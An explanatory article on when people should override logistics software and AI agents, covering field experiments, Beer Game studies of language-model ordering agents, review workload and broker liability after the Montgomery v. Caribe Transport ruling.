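The fall in switching is partly automatic, because a packer who already has the larger box has less reason to fetch another. A firm could eliminate almost all overrides just by prescribing very large boxes. Packing time is better evidence that the change helped. Switches fell by 5.7 percentage points, so each avoided switch would have to save about four-fifths of the usual packing time to explain the whole reduction. That is plausible if switching means taking everything out and starting again. Some of the time saved may also come from packers who could have used the small box but filled the larger one faster.

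Olin Blog reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The idea may also work on the road. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) found that, in a traffic simulation, route advice designed for drivers who ignore some of it consistently outperformed advice designed for drivers who always follow it.

Alibaba let packers override both algorithms, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if they were forbidden to switch. Packers still switched on nearly one in four targeted packages, and the experiment didn't measure how many of those switches were good decisions. To measure the value of overrides, a firm has to ignore some of them at random.

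### Merchants who keep products on the shelf

A retailer of replacement car parts tested its merchants' overrides in 2,815 stores. Its software recommended products to remove from the shelves, and the merchants, who choose what the stores sell, could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the other 85%, so it could compare the profits from both decisions on the same product.

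On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But they increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it only for mature and declining ones. This makes sense because a part for a recent car model has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may realize that thousands of those cars are about to need their first replacement. For a part that has sold for 15 years, the software already has most of the useful evidence.

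In one version of the analysis, the gain per store from overriding the software on a growing product was about two and a half times the loss from overriding it on a declining one. The average effect was still negative because few products were growing. A rule based on that average would have stopped merchants from overriding the software on any product, including those where their overrides helped most. Letting them override only on growing products would have kept most of the benefit and avoided the losses.

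Human adjustments had a much better average effect in a later experiment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could adjust the forecasts that an algorithm used to calculate how much to stock. Their adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. Only 521 of the 17,476 products studied were in their growth phase, so products with a short history can't have been the only source of the gain.

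The difference may come from where the person intervened. A merchant who corrects a forecast supplies a missing fact and leaves the calculation to the software, while one who rejects the final decision replaces the calculation too. Similarly, a dispatcher who knows that a loading dock won't open until two o'clock could enter the opening time and let the software rebuild the route, instead of moving the stop by hand and disrupting the ones around it. The two experiments involved different decisions, though, so they don't prove that correcting the input is always better.

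Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast doesn't always increase profit. Suppose a part earns $40 when it sells and costs $2 to keep in stock. It is worth stocking even with a 10% chance of a sale, although a forecast of "no sale" would be right nine times out of ten. A firm should therefore judge overrides by their effect on costs and service, not by whether the person or the software predicted more accurately.

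### Private information, habit and incentives

The merchants' results fit a wider pattern in which people can improve on software by using relevant facts it doesn't have. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding them when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. It also reports that overrides can do harm when managers respond to pressure from others or have incentives that conflict with the company's.

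Habit can have the same effect even when there is no conflict of interest. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), another field experiment, found that store managers kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. Managers who knew something about demand that the software didn't would also order later than it suggests on some days and earlier on others, so the firm can't distinguish habit from knowledge by timing alone and has to check the results. If shelves often run empty after postponed orders and stock piles up after rushed ones, the managers probably knew less than the software.

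IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider investigation, describes software that recommends where Amazon warehouse employees should work. Some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch the automation off. According to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, they objected that the software moved people away after brief dips in volume, although the packages might return minutes later, and that it lacked their knowledge of which workers were better suited to physically demanding jobs.

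Some managers had motives that were less helpful to the company, such as keeping extra people to protect the output of their own area. Amazon's internal documents also describe sites that hid working hours by editing time records. A manager could have both kinds of motive, since one who expects the packages to come back also has a convenient reason to keep the staff. Amazon says that the tests involve only a few US sites, that managers still make the final decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

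According to the documents, Amazon planned to make the software's decisions harder to override, partly because it couldn't measure an algorithm's accuracy while managers kept changing the results. That is a real problem, but if Amazon enforced the software's decisions everywhere, it would no longer see how the managers' choices turned out. Enforcing the recommendation on a random sample of shifts would allow a comparison, as it did in the car-parts stores. Amazon also has a reason to keep listening to its managers. In 2019 it told managers at one warehouse to rely on an earlier staffing program and mostly not to intervene. The former head of the warehouse's shipping department told BloombergQuint that his team would have done better than the software, which at first overreacted to modest changes.

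#### Some people override much better than others

An average across all employees can hide a few who are very good at overriding the software. The clearest evidence comes from courts, where Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. Bail is very different from freight, but a dispatch office may have a similar mix, and a firm that knew who its best dispatchers were could send them the difficult cases.

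Finding the people whose overrides reliably improve on the software's plan takes a lot of data. Suppose 30 dispatchers each make 20 overrides, and all of them are guessing, so each override has an even chance of beating the plan. About four of the 30 will still get at least 13 of their 20 right by chance. A manager who gave those four more authority would be rewarding luck. Collecting more overrides per person would help, and so would checking whether the apparent experts still do well the following month.

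### Approving a plan from a desk

Packers and drivers have information that someone approving plans on a screen usually lacks. A packer finds out that a box won't close, and a driver sees a locked gate. A planner who approves a booking usually sees the same data the software used, arranged to support the software's choice, and so has little new information to add and is prone to automation bias.

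*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) studied specialists who send critical-care teams to patients. These dispatchers were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest which team to send, and thought human oversight would be meaningful only if the person had reviewed the information from the emergency call. They also relied on information that no computer held. The dispatchers kept in their heads what field teams regularly reported doing and their own estimates of when each team would be free.

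An approval screen that showed only "Send team 4" would leave out the caller's description of the patient, and the algorithm's data wouldn't show that team 2 was about to finish nearby. A freight planner has a similar problem when the screen shows only a carrier's name, price and score. To catch a mistake, the planner needs to see the insurance certificate, the carrier's last few loads and any recent change of telephone number. The planner may also have heard that the carrier's drivers are about to strike, and the system should have a field for entering that.

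#### How workload lowers the catch rate

Even a good screen doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to read it. Suppose a planner receives 300 booking requests in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes five minutes. The planner can check at most 96 requests and has to approve the other 204 unread. If 2% of the requests are wrong and a proper check finds 80% of mistakes, the planner catches about one and a half of the day's six errors. In the rule for when a review is worthwhile, q is then about 26% rather than 80%.

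Now suppose the software can identify the 96 riskiest requests, which contain five of the six errors, and approves the rest itself.

| | Everything goes to the planner | Only the riskiest 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 300 | 96 |
| Errors among them | 6 | 5 |
| Proper checks | 96 | 96 |
| Errors caught | About 1.5 | 4 |

The planner catches more than twice as many errors after the firm removes two-thirds of the approvals. This calculation assumes that the software can recognize risky requests, which is harder when its confidence scores are unreliable. Simple criteria such as a new carrier, a changed bank account or an unusually low price may work better than those scores. The calculation also assumes that requests arrive evenly. If half of them arrive between eight and ten in the morning, the planner will still approve many of those without reading them.

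#### Making approval harder to do badly

Fewer requests give the planner more time for each one but don't guarantee an independent judgment. For a sample of important decisions, the system could show the evidence first and ask the planner to choose a carrier before revealing the software's choice. If the two choices differ, the planner has a specific disagreement to resolve. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits an $80,000 refrigerated load better than a change to a van's stops.

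A narrower question can help when there is less time. A planner can find a definite answer to "Does the insurance cover frozen food on the pickup date?" in a document, but may answer "Approve this carrier?" from a general impression already shaped by the software's recommendation. The planner might still miss a problem that the question doesn't mention, so the questions should come from the mistakes that have cost the firm the most.

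A tired planner also has a reason to approve a request if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation. Firms need those explanations to learn from overrides, but they could ask for the reason after the planner has stopped the booking, or offer a short list of common reasons. They could also ask for a reason for some approvals. Judging planners by the number of requests they clear will undo much of this, because those who check carefully will look slow.

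A firm can measure its catch rate by planting mistakes. For example, it could mix 50 false bookings into a month's requests, each with a carrier whose insurance has expired, and block any the planner approves before a tender goes out. If the planner catches 20 of them, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a plausible range of roughly 28% to 54%. The planted mistakes have to be as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate the catch rate. Planners should know about the tests. This will probably make them pay more attention, which is useful as long as the tests continue.

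## The Beer Game: supply chains run entirely by AI agents

In two studies from 2026, researchers let AI agents place every order in a small simulated supply chain, whereas UPS drivers, Alibaba packers and car-parts merchants could all replace the software's plan with their own. Both studies used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s that shows how delays destabilize a chain of firms.

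The Beer Game has four firms in a line: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three firms decide how many cases of beer to order from the next one up, and the factory decides how many to make. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an order takes a week to reach the supplier, and shipped goods take two weeks to arrive. Each firm pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case it owes its customer. The goal is to minimize the four firms' total cost.

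Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Suppose each firm keeps three weeks' worth of orders in stock or on the way, and expects future orders to match the latest one. The retailer has 12 cases, sells eight and is left with four. It now needs 24 to cover three weeks, so it orders 20. By the same rule, the wholesaler orders 68 and the distributor orders 260, although customers want only four more cases a week. When the retailer's next order drops back to eight, the wholesaler has far too much beer and orders nothing. Orders swing more at each step up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Human players often make it worse by forgetting about beer already on its way and ordering it again.

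The game tests inventory ordering, not routing or the choice of carrier. It is still relevant to firms that give linked decisions to AI, because one firm's order is the next firm's demand, and a mistake may not show up for weeks. The rule for when a review is worthwhile treats errors as independent, but in the Beer Game one bad order leads to others. A distributor that triples its order also needs about three times as many trucks.

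### AI agents against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each firm its own AI agent and ran each setup 30 times. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in teams under the same conditions. These are the averages for the 20-week game:

| Who ran the four firms | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 |
| GPT-4o mini, an older model | $7,093 |
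| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 |
| GPT-5 mini with shared demand data and a budget limit | $1,596 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 |
| Qwen-3 4B with shared demand data and a budget limit | $652 |

The best setup had costs 80% below the student average. It used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, though the paper's detailed results list the model as Qwen2.5 3B.

A few teams with very high costs raise the student average. The median team spent $1,735, so the best AI setup cost 62% less than a typical team, and GPT-5 mini did worse than a typical team unless it had help. The best student team spent only $695.50. However, Long and colleagues excluded one team that spent $208,920.

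Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Replacing "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised the best model's from $728 to $1,236. A firm should therefore repeat its tests after changing an agent's instructions, even if the change seems only to make them clearer.

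### Identical games with different results

Each model's costs varied across its 30 runs of the 25-week game, even though customer demand, instructions and starting conditions were the same in every run. Averages don't show this variation. The spread below is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average cost.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
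| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect is the swing in orders within one game. To measure agent bullwhip, the researchers take one firm's order in one week, such as the distributor's in week 15, and calculate its variance across the 30 runs. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences were larger further up the chain and in later weeks. An agent that orders slightly more in week 5 has different stock in week 6, so its later decisions differ too.

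The researchers also ran the game with customers buying exactly four cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, so changes in demand can't be the only cause.

A simplified model of the chain shows how quickly small differences can grow. If each agent adds a random amount with variance σ² to its target stock, the variance of the order placed by the kth firm is at least

**2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).**

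Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the firm wants to cover, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. Even if the latest order gets little weight (λ = 0.1) and the firm covers three weeks of demand, Γ is about 1.7. The factory's orders then have at least ten times the variance of the retailer's, or more than three times the standard deviation. The model allows negative orders and assumes that the agents' random choices are independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to the game.

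People are erratic too. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a bullwhip effect in teams of AI agents, but their orders varied much less than those of human players. Among the human teams at Georgia Tech, costs in the 20-week game had a spread of about 90%, even without the excluded team. That spread is between different groups, not repeated games by one group, but it suggests that AI agents can be unstable and still steadier than the people they replace. A fixed ordering formula is a stricter comparison because it always gives the same order for the same numbers.

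#### Why voting didn't help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order. Costly extremes remained, and the orders still varied widely between runs. Using the median answer gave similar results.

They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. The agents overreact to backlogs and overlook beer that is already on its way, and they repeat these mistakes when asked again. But if the mistakes were identical each time, every run would be equally bad, so the vote must also leave some randomness. If a model orders 8 cases in 51% of samples and 20 in the other 49%, a vote among 100 samples will still pick 20 nearly four times in ten. The runs then have different stock levels, and the delays magnify the difference.

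### Limiting what the agents can spend

A hard spending limit was one remedy that worked. After running out of stock, an agent sometimes ordered far more than it needed. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand, which blocked the largest of these orders.

In the 20-week game, a budget limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the best model. In the 25-week game, it cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%.

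A cap on order size usually affects the worst case more than the average. Suppose a wholesaler needs 40 cases, and its usual cost over the period is $1,000. In 28 of 30 runs the agent orders 40. In the other two it orders 200, and the extra 160 cases sit in the warehouse for ten weeks at $0.50 per case per week, adding $800. A cap of 60 reduces the surplus to 20 cases and the added cost to $100. The worst-case cost falls from $1,800 to $1,100, while the average falls from about $1,053 to $1,007.

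| | No cap | Cap of 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in an ordinary run | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost in a run with a panic order | $1,800 | $1,100 |
| Average over 30 runs | $1,053 | $1,007 |

The cap lowers the worst cost by 39% and the average by only about 4%.

Suppose a festival needs 200 cases. The cap limits the wholesaler to ordering 60 a week, so it is 140 cases short in the first week, 80 in the second and 20 in the third. At $1 per case per week, the delay costs $240. Each panic order that the cap blocks saves $700, so the cap saves money overall unless genuine large orders are about three times as common as panic orders. But if the festival buys its beer elsewhere and the wholesaler loses $10 on each of the 140 cases, the cap costs $1,400. In that case, the cap loses money overall if there is more than one genuine large order for every two panic orders. A firm can avoid most of this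 loss by escalating orders above the cap to a person instead of cutting them.

Unlike a real firm, the researchers already knew the total demand when they set the budget. A firm that bases its limit on last year's sales may block orders it needs in a year of rapid growth. A limit on total spending also allows one very large early order that leaves no money for later weeks, so a weekly limit is useful too.

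### Training one model on all four firms

The second remedy was to train Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own decisions. The model played many simulated games with randomly generated demand. For each order, the software added up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compared the total with the totals that followed the same firm's orders in the same week of other games. Training then made the model more likely to place the orders that led to lower costs.

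| Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game | Average cost | Highest cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| With the budget limit | About $1,240 | About $1,570 | 12% |
| After training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Training lowered the average cost much more than the budget limit did, but the limit achieved most of training's reduction in the highest cost and about the same spread in costs. A firm mainly worried about disasters could therefore start with a limit, which needs no training and works with models the firm can't modify. Adding the limit to the trained model improved results only slightly further.

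Long and colleagues tested several ways of scoring the agents. The results above come from one that scored each firm's orders on that firm's own costs, although they describe the method as learning from costs across the whole system. All four firms shared one model, which learned from their combined experience. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training at all. This suggests that the shared experience mattered more than a shared cost target. Independent companies may find this approach hard to copy, because they would have to let a common model learn from their orders and stock levels.

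### When more autonomy went with lower costs

Trumpler and colleagues used a ten-week Beer Game to ask whether more independent agents do better. They distinguish three ways in which an agent and another party can share a task:

- In delegation, the other party hands the task to the agent.
- In consultation, the agent asks for information or approval but remains responsible for the task.
- In collaboration, they plan or carry out the task together.

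The autonomy score, which measures how independently an agent works, accounts for delegation and consultation but not collaboration. An agent that planned every order jointly with an employee could therefore score as highly autonomous.

The researchers varied the instructions to one firm's agent at a time and ran 60 games for each firm. The table shows the estimated change in that firm's cost when its score rises by 0.2, for example from 0.7 to 0.9. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none.

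| Firm | Average cost | Change in cost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€39 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€42 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€12 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€14 | 0.018 |

More autonomy was associated with lower costs at the top of the chain and higher costs near the customer. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that firms at the top face more uncertainty and gain more from agents that plan for themselves, while retailers may need closer oversight so they don't overreact to customers. They recommend setting autonomy separately for each position in the chain.

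The evidence for this is weak. A strict correction for testing four firms would leave none of the four results statistically significant. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because an agent that is already doing badly may consult more often, which would link low autonomy with high costs. An order also takes at least four weeks to arrive, so anything ordered in the last four weeks of the game arrives too late to help.

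When the agents asked for approval, a simple program always said yes, so the study can't show whether human review would have helped the retailer or hurt the factory.

#### Adding a human reviewer

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested human review with 69 participants. Each participant managed one firm's stock in three games based on real sales data, with a different arrangement in each game. The AI combined a standard ordering formula with a language model that could depart from the formula.

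| Arrangement | Average profit score |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 0.482 |
| Person sees the AI's recommendation and reasons, then decides each order | 0.534 |
| AI decides, and a person can give guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Having people check every order raised the score by about 11%, while occasional guidance didn't help. People were especially useful when the AI failed to detect that a shipment was lost. This result favors human review more than most of the evidence from shops and warehouses does. But each participant managed only one product and could think about every order, and the score doesn't account for their time. A planner responsible for 5,000 products would have to approve most orders unread.

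### Stronger models and live freight

The models in Long and colleagues' tests are weak by current standards, but newer models don't automatically order better. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had AI run only the retailer, while the other three firms followed fixed formulas. With simple step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran up a cost of 46,700, compared with 25,400 for the older DeepSeek-V3. V4-Pro's cost was the same under five of the seven prompting methods, which suggests that it kept repeating one poor ordering pattern, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model orders well.

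*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of general tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The tests predate the strongest models of late 2026 and did not involve supply chains, so they are only limited evidence of how those models would play the Beer Game.

Stronger models can also avoid the problem by writing an ordering rule once instead of choosing every order. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, asked gpt-5.6-sol for programs that solve whole classes of inventory problems. In 19 cases where customers don't wait for missing goods, costs under its program averaged 1.27% less than under the best established method for each case. On new problems of this kind, gpt-5.6-sol's program beat the best established method every time, while costs under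 a program by gpt-5.1, released eight months earlier, were about 98% higher than under that method.

When Baek made the same request ten times, the programs' average costs differed by less than 1.3 percentage points for these problems, but by 6.8 points for problems with several levels of warehouses. Such differences matter less when they arise before the program is in use, because a firm can test ten programs, read the best one and keep it unchanged, instead of depending on a new answer from the model each week. However, the prompts gave the exact pattern of demand, which a real firm has to estimate.

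How far the Beer Game applies to freight depends on how long a decision's effects last. A poorly sequenced route mostly affects one day's deliveries, and planning starts afresh the next morning. Replenishment orders are much closer to the game, as are chains of agents like C.H. Robinson's, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

Suppose a distributor usually needs 20 truckloads a week, and its ordering agent suddenly orders 60. A booking agent could find all 60 trucks at fair rates, within any price ceiling, even if 40 are unnecessary. The firm also needs a volume limit, such as 30 truckloads a week, above which a person must confirm the order before the software tenders the extra loads. Dai and colleagues argue that an AI should get more autonomy only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person to handle escalations. Here the signal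 is the number of truckloads, the response is to hold the extra tenders, and the named person could be the planner on duty.

Before raising that limit, the firm could replay a difficult past week many times in a simulation and look at the worst result as well as the average. Thirty runs, as in Long and colleagues' study, would probably not be enough. If a disastrous order occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that it won't occur in any of 30 runs, and the firm would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

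## Montgomery v. Caribe Transport: who answers for the choice of carrier

A bad order in the Beer Game costs the four firms money, but a bad choice of carrier can injure people who have nothing to do with the shipment. Some brokers now leave that choice to software. In May 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law doesn't stop the people injured from suing the broker that chose the carrier.

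### A crash in Illinois

In 2017, Yosniel Varela-Mojena was driving a load of plastic pots through Illinois when his truck veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer, which had stopped at the side of the road. Montgomery lost a leg. Varela-Mojena was driving for the carrier Caribe Transport II, and the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the shipment. Montgomery sued the driver, the carrier and the broker.

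The claim against C.H. Robinson was for negligent hiring, also called negligent selection. Under this rule, a company must take reasonable care in choosing a contractor for work that could hurt people. According to the allegations described in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), Caribe had a "conditional" rating from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, when C.H. Robinson hired it. The agency had allegedly found problems with the carrier's driver qualifications, driving hours, vehicle maintenance and crash rate. Montgomery argued that C.H. Robinson knew, or should have known, that hiring such a carrier was reasonably likely to lead to a crash.

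The lower courts rejected the claim without deciding whether Montgomery was right. A 1994 federal law, the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a carrier or broker. Negligence claims rest on state law, so the trial court held that the Act preempted, or displaced, Montgomery's claim, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court agreed. The Eleventh Circuit had also protected brokers from such claims, but the Sixth and Ninth Circuits had allowed them, so a broker's legal risk depended on where the injured person sued.

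### Why the safety exception applies

An exception in the Act, 49 U.S.C. 14501(c)(2)(A), preserves each state's authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the courts that protected brokers had reasoned that this exception doesn't cover a broker's choice of carrier, because brokers don't own or operate trucks.

On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the safety exception allows the negligent-hiring claim to proceed. Both sides accepted that states regulate safety partly through duties of care, and negligent-hiring law imposes one of those duties. The remaining question was what "with respect to" means, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion for the Court gave it the ordinary meaning of "concerning". A duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so the exception applies.

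C.H. Robinson objected that such a wide exception would leave the preemption rule with no effect. Barrett answered that the exception covers only claims about motor vehicle safety. State laws on what carriers may charge or which highways they may use remain preempted if they have no link to safety. For example, a state law that set a minimum rate that brokers' negotiating software must offer, purely to raise truckers' incomes, would probably still be preempted.

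C.H. Robinson had a better argument about shipments within one state. A separate part of the Act preempts state regulation of brokers' intrastate business and has no safety exception, and it seems odd to protect brokers more on trips within a state than on trips between states. Barrett conceded that the reason for the difference wasn't obvious but declined to rewrite the text. A broker may therefore face less legal risk on a load from Memphis to Nashville than on one from Memphis to Charlotte. That would be a poor reason to let its software use weaker carriers for the Nashville load, since a crash does just as much harm on either route.

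### The concurrence and the open questions

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed with the result but called the case close. Federal law requires trucking companies, but not brokers, to carry accident insurance, which suggests that Congress may not have expected injured people to sue brokers. Kavanaugh gave more weight to the purpose of the 1994 Act, which deregulated the economics of trucking and left most safety law in place. The FMCSA requires brokers to choose a registered carrier but sets no other safety standard for the choice, so preemption would have left it almost unregulated.

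Kavanaugh also described two limits on liability. A broker that acted reasonably and hired a reputable carrier should be able to defend itself. The injured person must also show proximate cause, a close enough link between the careless choice and the injury. If a broker ignored a carrier's bad brake inspections, but a car running a red light caused the crash, that link is probably missing. He accepted that lawsuits, insurance and extra vetting will cost brokers money even when they win, and that consumers will pay part of that cost.

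The justices sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit without deciding whether C.H. Robinson was negligent. They also didn't define ordinary care or list the safety data that a broker must check, and nothing in the opinion concerns AI. But Barrett described the claim broadly, as one company negligently hiring another to transport goods, so shippers that choose their own carriers, including those that use project44's agent, also have reason to take the ruling seriously.

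### A satisfactory rating before a Dallas jury

In July 2026, a jury in Dallas County, Texas, awarded $604 million in *Lipe v. Lupus Superior*, a case about a 2021 crash in Mississippi that killed the truck driver and three other people. C.H. Robinson was again the broker, and Lupus Superior was the carrier. Unlike Caribe, Lupus had a "satisfactory" rating, the highest the FMCSA gives. In *C.H. Robinson statement*, Capers (2026), the company's chief legal officer, writes that Lupus had safely delivered nearly 270 loads for its customers. According to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case*, the plaintiffs presented evidence that federal safety alerts had flagged Lupus for unsafe driving for more than a year before the crash.

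These alerts come from a different system than the rating. The FMCSA scores carriers in categories such as unsafe driving and compliance with driving hours, and may intervene when a score exceeds a set threshold. *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Lupus exceeded the threshold in two categories. The Transportation Intermediaries Association (TIA), which represents brokers, says the jury saw data that brokers can't get. Rob Carpenter, a safety consultant, argues that public records contained enough warnings, including 28 changes to the carrier's operating authority in 13 years, most of them revocations followed by reinstatement. But many of the violations Carpenter lists happened after the crash, so no one could have known about them in 2021.

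The jury assigned 45% of the responsibility to the driver, 32% to Lupus and 23% to C.H. Robinson, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson Faces $604 Million Verdict*. The jury also found that the driver was a "borrowed employee" of C.H. Robinson, working under its control. This can make the broker vicariously liable for the driver's negligence, as an employer would be, even if it chose the carrier carefully. If C.H. Robinson must also pay the driver's share, its total rises to 68%, or about $411 million. C.H. Robinson denies that it employed or controlled the driver and is appealing. Chiem (2026) reported in *Transpo Tracker* in October that the judge had confirmed the verdict.

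Better vetting would not remove this second kind of liability, and some kinds of supervision could increase it. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes the difficulty of overseeing carriers without controlling them. Software that checks a carrier's record before booking is safer than software that tells the driver which road to take and when to stop, which may help a plaintiff prove control.

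The plaintiffs also said that the driver had told both companies he was too sick to continue. C.H. Robinson denies hearing from him. Capers says the carrier reported that its driver had stopped, and that C.H. Robinson then moved the delivery back four days without knowing that he had kept driving. A broker's AI agent could easily treat a message about a sick driver as a scheduling problem and calculate a new arrival time. It should pass the message to an employee, who can make sure the carrier knows and has taken the driver off the road.

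### Putting a software-chosen carrier through the standard

What follows is analysis, not law. Both crashes happened before C.H. Robinson built its first AI agents, so neither case tested an AI's choice of carrier. A broker that wanted to show reasonable care could sort carriers into three bands:

| Safety check | Example | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | No registration, no valid insurance or an "unsatisfactory" rating | The software excludes the carrier | The failed test and the date of the data |
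| Unclear | A "conditional" rating, a safety alert or too little history to judge | A person decides | The evidence shown, the questions asked, the answers and the reason for the decision |
| Passes | Valid papers, no alerts and a sufficient record of inspections or completed loads | The software books within its price limits | The data, the version of the rule and the other carriers considered |

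Caribe's conditional rating would have sent it to a human reviewer, who could have asked what the carrier had done about drivers' hours and maintenance and rejected it if the answers were poor. A rule based only on the federal rating would have booked Lupus automatically, while one that included safety alerts would have escalated it.

A broker that can't see the official scores can still build its own from the data it can get. C.H. Robinson does something like this. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, published an email in which the company told a carrier that it exceeded the thresholds of "C.H. Robinson's scoring model based on data from the FMCSA".

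#### When a safety review is worth its cost

More loads are worth reviewing once the possible loss includes harm to people on the road as well as to the goods. C.H. Robinson says that injured people or their families file one serious accident claim for every 500 million miles driven on its customers' loads, or about 1.2 for every million 600-mile trips. Suppose that each such accident causes $10 million of harm, and that a $10 review would prevent half of them by leading to a safer carrier. Reviewing a 600-mile load then saves $6 on average, less than the review costs. If the carrier is five times as likely to crash, the review saves $30 and is worth doing.

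Negligence law has a similar test. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Juries don't have to use this formula, and a jury that has just heard how three people died may not accept that a $10 check was too expensive. The formula is still a reasonable way to decide where the middle band should start.

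#### What the record can prove

The record has to preserve the data as it was when the software used it. Suppose a broker books a carrier in August, the carrier's rating falls in September, and someone hurt on the August trip sues the next year. Anyone who looks up the carrier then will find the lower rating. A dated copy of the August data shows what the broker could have known when it chose the carrier.

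Logs can also hurt the broker. If the record shows that the software received two safety alerts and booked the carrier anyway because it was $80 cheaper, the plaintiff's lawyer will show that page to the jury. But a broker with no record would have to rely on an employee's memory of one booking among thousands. Harish Abbott, who runs Augment, which sells AI to logistics firms, told Heavy Duty Trucking that the ruling creates "new urgency" to document how brokers select carriers. Abbott has a commercial interest in this, but law firms give similar advice. Colodny Fass, for example, recommends that companies review their vetting procedures and recordkeeping.

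### Does a human signature protect the broker?

A broker might have an employee approve every carrier so that it can tell a jury that a person made the decision. If the broker considers 500 carriers a day, one reviewer working eight hours would have less than a minute for each.

| | Approves everything | Three bands |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by rule | 0 | 40 |
| Booked by rule | 0 | 420 |
| Sent to the reviewer | 500 | 40 |
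| Time for each review | 58 seconds | 12 minutes |

Like the planner with 300 booking requests a shift, the first reviewer has no time to investigate, and the time stamps would let a plaintiff's lawyer prove how short each check was. Only the second reviewer has time to call the carrier with questions and read its inspection reports. Kavanaugh quoted Montgomery's own lawyer as telling the Court that a broker won't have a problem "if it's asking the hard questions of the carrier".

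The second broker's 420 automatic bookings are also easier to defend than 420 quick signatures, provided the rule is sound. The broker can explain each test and show that every carrier had to pass it, even when trucks were scarce. But if the rule is flawed, for example because it ignores safety alerts, the broker repeats the same mistake on thousands of loads and keeps a record of each one. The broker should also record why it chose its thresholds and check them against later crashes and inspections.

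Exceptions need the most care. If an employee books a carrier that the rule excludes because no other truck is available, and that truck crashes, the broker's own records will list the carrier as unsafe. The broker could make some exclusions impossible to override and allow exceptions to the others only with a written reason and a second employee's approval.

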